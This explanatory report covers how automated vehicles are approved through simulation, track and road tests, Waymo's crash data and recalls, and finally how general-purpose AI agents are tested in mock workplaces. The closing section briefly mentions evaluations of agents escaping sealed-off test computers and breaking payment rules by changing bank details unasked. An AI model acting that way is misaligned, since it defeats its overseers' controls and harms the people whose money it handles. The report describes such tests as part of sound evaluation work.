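The World Forum's experts had spent years working on the multi-pillar method, which combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run thousands of emergencies, a track test can stage a few of them with a real car, and road driving adds ordinary traffic. The master document had grown from 46 pages to 103 by its second version, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

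The EU put the same approach into law in August 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* on the approval of fully automated vehicles, which it amended in March 2026. In July 2024 the UN drafters began turning their own advice on simulation into binding rules.

Two documents help manufacturers and authorities apply these rules. The UN working party submitted its Guidance and Interpretation Document to the World Forum on 13 November 2026. It uses examples to explain the regulatory text, including the sections on simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The EU's detailed counterpart, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), sets out step-by-step methods for checking a simulator. Its advice is voluntary and concerns the EU regulation, but the UN rules developed from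 the same work.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks over the product's whole life. Auditors examine these procedures, and a company might have to show them, for example, who can stop a software release and what happens when a test driver reports a near miss. This is close to the evidence of good engineering that Koopman wanted in place of a minimum age.

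The safety case comes next. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For a shuttle bus, it might claim that the bus poses no unreasonable risk on its route. Narrower claims would support this, such as that the bus detects pedestrians in the rain and that it stops safely if a sensor fails. Each narrower claim would refer to test results.

The tests must cover normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and system failures. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. The manufacturer must explain how it generated and selected its scenarios, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that they cover enough of the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the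 claims.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, overstates the paragraphs it quotes when it summarizes them as "miles driven is not evidence." Road tests are one of the three pillars, but a manufacturer can't rely on a large total of miles if most of them were on dry, empty roads.

The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed an explanation of this provision in April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under the proposal, assessors choose scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in the safety case. They may test inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, they could check how a shuttle designed for fair weather behaves in fog. They may also test in simulation if the simulator can handle the scenario.

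After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each vehicle carries a device that records safety data. Ciuffo and colleagues see in-service reports as a way to check the information used to approve the vehicle for the market and to find situations that nobody had thought to test.

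Crashes are too rare to reveal safety problems quickly, so the Commission has studied measures that might reveal them sooner. It tested several on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes of human drivers, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Ranking by distance to the vehicle in front would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This comparison is fairly easy because cars are usually close together just before they collide. Authorities would need to know whether a fleet that often leaves short gaps later has more crashes.

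### The competent and careful driver

The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This is a higher standard than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. No register lists competent and careful drivers, so manufacturers and authorities have to define the standard in numbers.

One way is to set a limit for the whole service. The EU regulation has the manufacturer define its own acceptance criterion, taking account of crash data, careful human driving and the state of the technology. A footnote gives the example of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer could not demonstrate this by test driving, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or nearly seven years for 1,000 vehicles driving 12 hours a day. The figure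 also comes from crash records for cars, lorries, buses and coaches, so it reflects careless drivers as well as careful ones.

The other way is to model how a careful driver would act in a single scenario. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes such a model. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

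If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers 16 metres during the same 1.15-second reaction time. Braking at an assumed 7 m/s², it needs another 14 metres to stop. The model driver therefore avoids anyone who steps out at least 30 metres ahead, and an automated system that hit such a pedestrian would fail the comparison. At 25 metres, the model driver hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, so the system would have to avoid the collision or hit the pedestrian at a lower speed.

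How demanding the standard is depends largely on the assumed reaction time. A model driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 35 metres to stop, which would excuse many more collisions. The model also leaves out anticipation. A careful driver may slow down on seeing a parked van that could hide a child, a habit the British hazard perception test is meant to encourage. The UN experts have not settled how to assess vehicles against the competent and careful driver, and the topic is on the agenda for their meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

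### The credibility assessment

A credibility assessment is a structured check of whether a simulation is accurate enough for the claim it supports. It examines the simulator, not the car's driving. In Kane's terms, it supplies evidence for extrapolation.

Ciuffo and colleagues would have the manufacturer begin by stating what the simulation is for. They distinguish four uses:

- learning about the system, with no credit towards approval;
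- finding the critical cases to test physically;
- partial credit, where simulation covers some of the required tests and physical tests cover the rest;
- full credit, where simulation replaces the physical tests.

These uses resemble the roles a simulated score can play in driver licensing. In both, more proof is required when an error would have more serious consequences. For example, a simulator needs the most thorough check when it provides the only evidence that a car brakes for children.

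The manufacturer also has to manage its data and models. It should archive every version of the simulator that contributed to the approval, with its assumptions and known limits, and be able to trace each input to its source. If engineers measured tyre grip with an instrument accurate to 5%, the simulated grip cannot be more accurate than that. Evidence gathered before a major change to the simulator counts for less afterwards.

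Staff competence also counts. Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce a NASA scale that runs from an engineering or science degree to extensive experience of the particular simulation. Training should cover how to recognise unrealistic results, because an inexperienced analyst might accept a simulated car that stops from 50 km/h in eight metres, which is impossible on ordinary tyres.

Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. For example, a simulator calculates the car's position in small time steps. If halving the step from 0.02 to 0.01 seconds moves the stopping point by a metre, the result depends on the step size and nobody should rely on it. Engineers also slightly vary inputs such as tyre grip to find out which ones affect the result most and need the most careful measurement.

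Validation means checking whether simulated results match the real world. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend checking the parts separately and then the whole. Engineers first replay a recorded drive in simulation and compare the simulated sensor signals with the real ones. They then compare what the software detects in each, and finally let the software drive both in simulation and in the real world. Sweden did not compare simulated with real driving before it relied on its simulator test for drivers with visual field loss.

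The simplest simulated sensors take the position of every object directly from the simulation program, as in Mcity's tests of Autoware, so they never miss a pedestrian or detect one who isn't there. Ciuffo and colleagues call for the most realistic sensor models where detection is critical.

Two further rules guard against comparisons that make a simulator look more accurate than it is. The manufacturer should validate the simulator on different scenarios from those it used to adjust it. Mcity's match with Michigan's crash rate does not meet this condition. The manufacturer also has to state the range of conditions that the comparison covered, and how far beyond that range it intends to use the simulator. Much of the scheme comes from NASA, which developed it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers assessed the damage from a piece of insulating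 foam using a model that nobody had checked on pieces close to that size.

The manufacturer then has to estimate the uncertainty of its results. More measurement can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, such as not knowing the exact grip of a road surface, but it can't remove real variation. A common method is to repeat a simulated run many times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their plausible ranges. A single run can mislead, because the car might stop safely in that run but collide in 30 of 1,000 randomised runs.

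Finally, assessors need to be able to repeat the runs. Ciuffo and colleagues propose that, for as long as manufacturers support a driving system, they keep what they need to re-run its simulations. Since confirmatory tests can be virtual, an assessor could ask to repeat a run or change the pedestrian's speed. This would expose selective reporting and results that hold only for one exact set of values, but not an error in the simulator itself, because every repeat would contain it.

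### One pedestrian on the track and in the simulator

Suppose a manufacturer wants partial credit for simulated tests in which a child steps out from behind a van. On a track, engineers run the test ten times, using a dummy that steps out 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. They then run the same scenario in the simulator, which gives an identical result every time. The figures in this example are invented, but the measures are among those Ciuffo and colleagues describe.

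| Quantity | Track (average) | Simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the dummy when the car detects it | 33.0 m | 33.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Greatest deceleration | 7.0 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² | 1.4% |
| Speed throughout the run | – | – | 0.2 m/s (typical error) |
| Gap left when the car stops | 4.0 m | 4.6 m | 0.6 m |

The figure for deceleration is the difference between the two peaks divided by the real peak. For speed, engineers compare the whole recording and calculate the root mean square error:

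√[(1/N) × Σ (simulated speedᵢ − real speedᵢ)²]

where N is the number of moments compared. They have to line up the two recordings first, and the choice of starting point matters. One common method starts the clock when a signal first reaches a set level. If they start it when the car begins to brake, they hide the fact that the simulated car reacted sooner. Starting it when the dummy begins to move keeps that difference visible.

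The speeds and decelerations agree well, but the simulated car stops 0.6 metres earlier, mainly because it detects the dummy 0.03 seconds sooner. To decide whether this could be chance, the engineers can use a t-test, which compares the difference with the spread of the track results:

t = (track average − simulated value) × √n / s

where n is the number of track runs and s is their standard deviation. If s is 0.5 metres, t is −3.8. With ten runs, anything beyond ±2.26 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the simulator really is too optimistic.

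The test has a serious weakness as a pass mark, because it assumes the simulator is accurate and looks for evidence against that. If the engineers had run the track test only three times and found the same averages and spread, t would have been −2.1 and the threshold ±4.30. The simulator would have passed only because there was less evidence. A manufacturer that used this test alone would have a reason to do fewer track runs.

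A better approach is to set the largest acceptable error in advance and require the manufacturer to show that the real error is smaller. The limit should depend on the claim. If the manufacturer wants to show that the car avoids the child in 200 simulated variations, and the smallest simulated gap is 1.5 metres, a simulator that overstates the gap by no more than 1 metre would be accurate enough. After ten track runs, the 95% confidence interval for the error is 0.2 to just under 1.0 metres, so the simulator narrowly meets the limit. After three runs, the interval would reach 1.8 metres and the simulator would rightly fail.

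If the smallest gap were 0.5 metres, a 1-metre limit would be too loose, and the manufacturer would have to improve the simulator or test the tightest cases on the track. The engineers would also need comparisons at other speeds and in other conditions, since ten runs at 50 km/h in dry daylight provide little evidence about the simulator's error on a wet night.

### Who sets the limits

The rules leave most limits of this kind to the manufacturer and the authority. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to give meaningful thresholds for every possible simulator. Instead, the manufacturer proposes and justifies how credible its simulation needs to be, and agrees this level with the authority. Under Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer also sets its own targets for coverage.

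The rules contain few fixed numbers, and most of them do not limit how far a simulator may differ from a track. For example, GlobalAutoRegs reports that the amendments UN experts proposed to the Global Technical Regulation in May 2026 included a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback manoeuvres and a requirement to store images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.

The scoring schemes in the EU guidance do not set a pass mark either. In one, assessors score six aspects of a simulation from 0 to 3 and report the lowest, average and highest scores. Reporting all three is sensible because a simulator that scored 3 on five aspects and 0 on validation would average 2.5, even though nobody had compared it with a real car.

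### Objections and the regulators' replies

The lack of a pass mark has drawn some criticism. The motoring journalist Holger Holzer called the demands on driving skill "manageable" in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. The regulators chose this approach deliberately. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the expert group, told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run driver licensing in the United States, also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in comments sent to NHTSA in February (AAMVA, 2026).

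Flexibility is useful because a car that parks itself at walking pace and a lorry that drives itself on a motorway need different limits, and because developers can tune their software to a fixed list of scenarios. But it also lets two authorities demand different levels of proof for the same kind of vehicle. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country can put vehicles on the roads of many others. Regulators are addressing this with the interpretation document, which is meant to make authorities apply the rules in the same way, and a series of workshops on implementation, the first of which took place on 15 October 2026.

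A more serious objection is that the manufacturer builds the simulator, writes the scenarios, chooses the error measures and reports the results. Ohio had a milder version of this problem when people with a stake in the simulator company analysed the simulator's accuracy. Industry also helped to write the UN rules. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, says in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that its experts helped to design the framework, and it expects the framework to help companies that sell validation tools.

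The regulators rely on audits, credibility criteria and confirmatory tests to address this. During the drafting, the engineering association SAE proposed letting assessors name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could go further and choose a few new scenarios after the manufacturer has frozen its simulator. The manufacturer would submit its simulated results before anyone ran the scenarios on a track, so it could not adjust the simulator to match the track results. A few such predictions would be better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than a long report on cases the manufacturer had picked.

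Some gaps are in the text of Regulation No. 185 itself. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements that no assessment provision covers, as well as assessment provisions without a corresponding requirement. The experts will take up such problems in a second phase of work from 2026 to 2028.

Japan has raised a harder problem with systems that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. It is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision or to reproduce what it did. This also weakens the credibility assessment. In a conventional system, engineers can compare the objects that the software detects on the track with those it detects in the simulator. A single model may not produce a list of detected objects, so engineers can compare only how the car moves. That comparison would not reveal whether the simulated car braked at the right moment for the wrong reason,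 such as an artefact in the graphics. Japan has proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules afterwards.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as the "definitive validation of this technology". The credibility assessment also needs validating. Experts from several industries have agreed on what a trustworthy simulation should have, but Ciuffo and colleagues present no evidence that simulators with high scores predict road performance better than those with low scores. In-service monitoring could supply that evidence. If a manufacturer had to state before approval how often its vehicles would brake hard or come within a metre of a pedestrian, the authority could compare those predictions with the first year's records, long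 before there were enough crashes to analyse.

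## Waymo's simulated crashes and its road record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, offers the best chance to check whether simulated safety results predict safety on the road. It has published such results since 2020, and its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. A proper check would forecast the crashes of one version of the software in the simulator, then count that version's crashes in traffic.

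### How far a car would have to drive

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive the car and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Call the chance of a death in any one mile F, so that F = 0.0000000109. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the car is no worse than average, this chance must be no more than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

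n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles, assuming nobody dies. By the same method, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Reported injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to compare injury rates.

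By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, very close to the distance in the calculation. But the calculation assumes a driver that never changes, and Waymo updated its software repeatedly over those miles. Its headline figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone died. And a regulator has to decide whether to approve the cars before they share the road with the public, when no such record exists.

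### Making rare dangers common

Simulated miles cost little, but crashes are as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran 234 million simulations of a car driving 400 metres along a two-lane highway in ordinary traffic. The car crashed in only about 37 of them.

Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test makes the other drivers behave dangerously more often and then corrects for it. Every tenth of a second, each simulated driver chooses one of 33 actions: 31 levels of braking or acceleration, and a lane change to either side. The probabilities come from recordings of real driving, except at critical moments, when a neural network raises the chance that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move.

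As in Mcity's test, each run gets a weight, here built up moment by moment:

W = Π [P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)]

As before, p and q are the probabilities in ordinary traffic and in the test. The traffic situation at moment k is sₖ, and uₖ is what the other drivers do next. Π multiplies the ratios for all the moments. The ratio is 1 wherever the test does not change the probabilities.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the tested car crashes in 20% of those cases. Its true crash rate is then 2 per million trips, and 1,000 ordinary simulated trips would almost certainly contain no crashes. If the test instead includes a cut-in on half of all trips, 1,000 trips will contain about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their frequency in the test, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The weights add up to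 0.002, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives the true rate of 2 per million.

In the accelerated version of the highway test, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, both overall and by type of crash, matched those from the ordinary runs within the precision of the tests. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs, instead of 190 million, to estimate the rate to within 30%. They also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware among virtual cars on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 runs on one and 117 on the other.

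### When the simulated traffic is wrong

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, by which they mean only that the accelerated test gives the same result, on average, as ordinary simulated traffic. They take that result to represent real safety because they built the simulated traffic from recordings of real driving. But such recordings contain few crashes, so they provide little information about what people do in the last second before a crash.

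Errors in the simulated traffic pass straight into the result. The table uses the cut-in example, with rates per million trips.

| What happens on real roads | Simulated crash rate | Real crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as the simulator assumes | 2 | 2 |
| Drivers cut in four times as often | 2 | 8 |
| Drivers who cut in leave less room, so the car crashes in 40% of cases | 2 | 4 |
| Both of these | 2 | 16 |
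| One trip in 200,000 meets a hazard missing from the simulator, and the car always crashes | 2 | 7 |

The 95% confidence interval doesn't reflect this. With 100 crashes in 1,000 simulated trips, it runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 per million in every row, and more simulated trips would only narrow it around 2. Weighting can't correct the last row, because a hazard that never occurs in the simulator causes no crashes to weight. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but left conditions such as the weather for later work.

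Some researchers have begun to measure how much simulated crashes differ from real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) divides each crash into four stages: a driver forms an intention, someone becomes aware of the risk, someone reacts, and the vehicles collide. Real drivers mostly brake in an emergency, and the study's own crash generator, CrashSim, reproduced this reaction. It also came closer to the real sequence of stages than competing generators.

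The study also compares the mix of crash types. One measure, the total variation distance, is the share of simulated crashes that would have to change type to match the real mix. If 50% of real crashes were rear-end collisions and 30% happened at junctions, and a simulator swapped these shares, the distance would be 0.2. The check is useful, but CrashSim's developers were assessing their own product. A simulator can also produce lifelike crashes in the right proportions but far too many or too few of them.

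Published crash rates for the same software depend heavily on how each study is set up. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware crashes about once every 240 miles in simulation, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Mcity later estimated one crash every 330 miles, or 1,000 times the human rate. More than half of the gap between the two multiples comes from the human crash rates used, which were 1.86 per million miles in *TeraSim* and about 3 in Mcity's study.

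### Fatal crashes replayed with Waymo's software

Waymo's best-known simulated results come from the area around Chandler, Arizona, where it ran an early driverless taxi service. In a study published in 2021, its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened there between 2008 and 2017, then reran them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software replaced the driver who had set off the crash in 52 simulations and the other driver in 39, so some crashes were simulated twice.

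Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes in simulation when it replaced the driver who had set off the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. It made no difference to the rest, in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

The perfect score in the first role is limited evidence of driving skill. People cause fatal crashes by speeding, running red lights or driving drunk, and software that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights removes the cause as soon as it takes over. The 39 simulations in the second role are a better test of skill, because the software still has to respond to a danger it didn't create.

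The choice of crashes also favours the software. A list of fatal crashes leaves out human drivers who swerved in time, so the human success rate on it is always zero. Waymo addressed this in 2022 by running a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, similar to but stricter than the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. In reconstructed Arizona crashes, again as the driver who had to respond, the model avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The model cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, and the software cut it by 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from paying attention, and the software avoided two more crashes in every 16 than the model of an attentive driver did.

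The same model was the standard in Waymo's wider programme of collision avoidance tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that track tests take too long to repeat in large numbers for every software release, so many of the scenarios are fully synthetic simulations. The paper criticises earlier simulated tests that ignored perception or replaced it with a simple correction factor.

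The simulator used for the reconstructions models perception. According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), it simulates the sensors' range, field of view and delays and runs the same driving software as the real cars, and its results are checked against onboard tests. This makes it a more complete test than the Mcity runs in which Autoware received every object's location from the computer.

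Replaying old crashes can't show what new ones the software might cause, however good the sensors are. Every crash in the Arizona set began with a human mistake, so a car's score would not fall if it tended to stop for no reason on a fast road or follow another car into a closed lane. Waymo has never claimed that simulation is enough. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor real driving alone can support a confident decision that a system is ready.

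### Waymo's crash rates on the road

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. The latest figures cover miles driven up to June 2026. The last column is calculated from the published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers |
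|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 and 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 and 437 |

The estimated reduction is imprecise because there were only three serious crashes, but it is large even at the low end of the uncertainty range. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval is about 85% to 99%.

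Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar results over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-recorded crashes than human drivers. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

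Crash rates for human drivers are harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo has to report every crash with an injury or an opened airbag, whereas people often don't call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, since by a national estimate 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbags or serious injuries, so those comparisons may make its cars look worse than they are.

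Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where in each city its cars drive. The adjusted human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Much of the variation in Waymo's apparent advantage between cities therefore depends on how well it has estimated the human rate. But even if the true human rate were half the estimate, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

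The average human driver is also a lower standard than the careful driver in the UN rules. Many people drive older cars, but this explains little of Waymo's advantage in insurance claims for injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which these claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people in recent cars with modern driver assistance.

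Outsiders can't fully check these rates. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, notes that Waymo's mileage comes from its own reports, that other operators publish little or no mileage data, and that no national rule requires operators to publish it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. This comparison needs no mileage data, but it can't show how often the cars crash.

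The figures also apply only to certain roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver. Only several large errors, all in Waymo's favour, could explain away the difference.

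### Whether the simulations predicted the road record

In the Arizona simulations of past fatal crashes, Waymo's software avoided 82% of those in which it replaced the driver who had not initiated the crash. On the road, Waymo's cars have an injury crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers. The two figures match by coincidence, since the road figure compares crash rates, mostly for much milder crashes, and comes from later software in five metropolitan areas.

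Crash types offer a slightly better comparison. The simulated car could not prevent other vehicles from hitting it from behind. On the road, among the types of injury crash that Waymo has clearly reduced, front-to-rear collisions show the smallest reduction. Waymo had 88 of them, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers, while it had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. This fits the simulations, but the road figures count front-to-rear crashes regardless of which car hit which, and it was predictable without simulations that a cautious car would still be hit from behind.

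Waymo did once run simulations with the same software version as the car on the road. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), it simulated what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another vehicle, Waymo sometimes also had to simulate how the other driver would have reacted. These outcomes can't be checked against what happened on the road, because the safety driver had already intervened.

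A full check of the simulator would need a forecast for one version of the system and one type of crash, followed by a count of those crashes on the road. Waymo's public safety figures compare its cars with human drivers, not with earlier forecasts. The company calls these figures "retrospective validation" and uses separate methods to decide whether a system is ready. In a September 2026 post, it refers readers to its acceptance criteria for the formal review before deployment. The simulations and the road record are both favourable, but one does not confirm the other, because safe cars would have had good results in both even if the simulator greatly overstated their safety.

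Injury crashes are so rare that this check would be difficult even with Waymo's data. The fleet drove roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. In a month on the road, one software version would have about ten injury crashes, and fewer than one of them would be a collision between vehicles at a junction. Ten crashes would be consistent with any forecast between about 5 and 18. Ohio could match thousands of learners' simulated drives with their later crashes because each learner was a separate driver, whereas a whole Waymo fleet running one version counts as a single driver. To test a forecast for one version, Waymo would have to use events much more common than injury crashes.

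### Closed lanes and stopped school buses

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved cars driving into construction zones. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six of its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways in April. It restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

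Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the vehicles' software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and another three times on 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. The state's regulator told KQED that the latest incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after those in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It is still working on a permanent fix.

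According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn recall caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have affected its crash rates even if those rates had included freeways. Crews working behind cones rely on drivers to stay out, and the cars' excellent driving at junctions does little to protect them.

Testing had not prevented these failures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo expands in stages, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. The June recall report describes the changes to the software but not how Waymo tested them, so it is unclear whether simulation was at fault. The tests may have lacked the layouts that the cars mishandled in October, or included them but used cones and signs that were easier to recognise than real ones. Waymo may also have tested the layouts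 realistically and accepted a small remaining risk. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an assessor would need the test records to tell them apart.

Two other recalls concerned the car's decisions after it had detected a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a faster road and might slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A simulator with perfect sensors could in principle have revealed both faults if its scenarios had included the relevant flood and school bus situations.

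The school bus fix is now in doubt too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo could forecast in simulation how often the updated cars would illegally pass a stopped school bus, and compare that forecast with what happened on the road. This would be easy to do within weeks, unlike the same check for crashes, because a fleet of this size must meet stopped school buses on most school days.

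## Simulated deployment tests for general-purpose AI agents

A driverless taxi does one job, and governments have decades of crash records for people who do the same job. A general-purpose AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that uses software tools to do whatever task its user sets. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, draft emails and test software. Before release, developers test such agents in simulated workplaces to help decide who may use them and what safeguards they need.

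### Building a mock workplace

To test whether an agent can pay invoices, testers invent a company with forty suppliers, a year of past payments and a rule that staff must confirm any change of bank details with the supplier's usual contact. Then they build a mailbox, a ledger and a payment page that work like ordinary office software but move no money. The mailbox holds the day's invoices, some with common faults such as a missing order number, and an email from a fraudster who poses as a supplier and gives a new account number. The agent gets an instruction such as "clear today's invoices" and works until it reports that it has finished.

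A program can score much of this by checking that the ledger shows the right amounts in the right accounts. It also has to check the steps the agent took, because an agent that changed the bank details without asking has broken the rule even if the request was genuine. Work with no single right answer needs a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another AI model marks one by one.

Published tests vary in length and realism. In one task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, described by the research group Epoch AI, the AI plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to quote for an order. It gets the customer's request and a price spreadsheet, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and hands in an Excel file. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the agent has to follow the organisation's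 rules without constant direction, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Of the 18 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, completing 69.6% of its workdays, while 13 completed fewer than 20%.

### From test results to a release

Developers describe their tests in a system card, which they publish with the model. One recent card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers a model that the company released in two forms on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that need fewer restrictions for beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

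Office work is a small part of what Anthropic tested. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's sections, which include biological and cyber risks, escapes from sealed-off test computers, impossible tasks and behaviour in pilot use. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its safety policy and rates the remaining risks. It rated the risk from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, as low.

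Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating and thinks the process usually leads to good decisions, but he describes it as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He wants to know what result on the biology tests would have crossed the next threshold. Unlike a learner driver, who can look up how many faults mean a fail, a reader of the card cannot tell how much worse the results would have had to be to cross it.

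He also disputed Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so no test of the released model could have settled the question.

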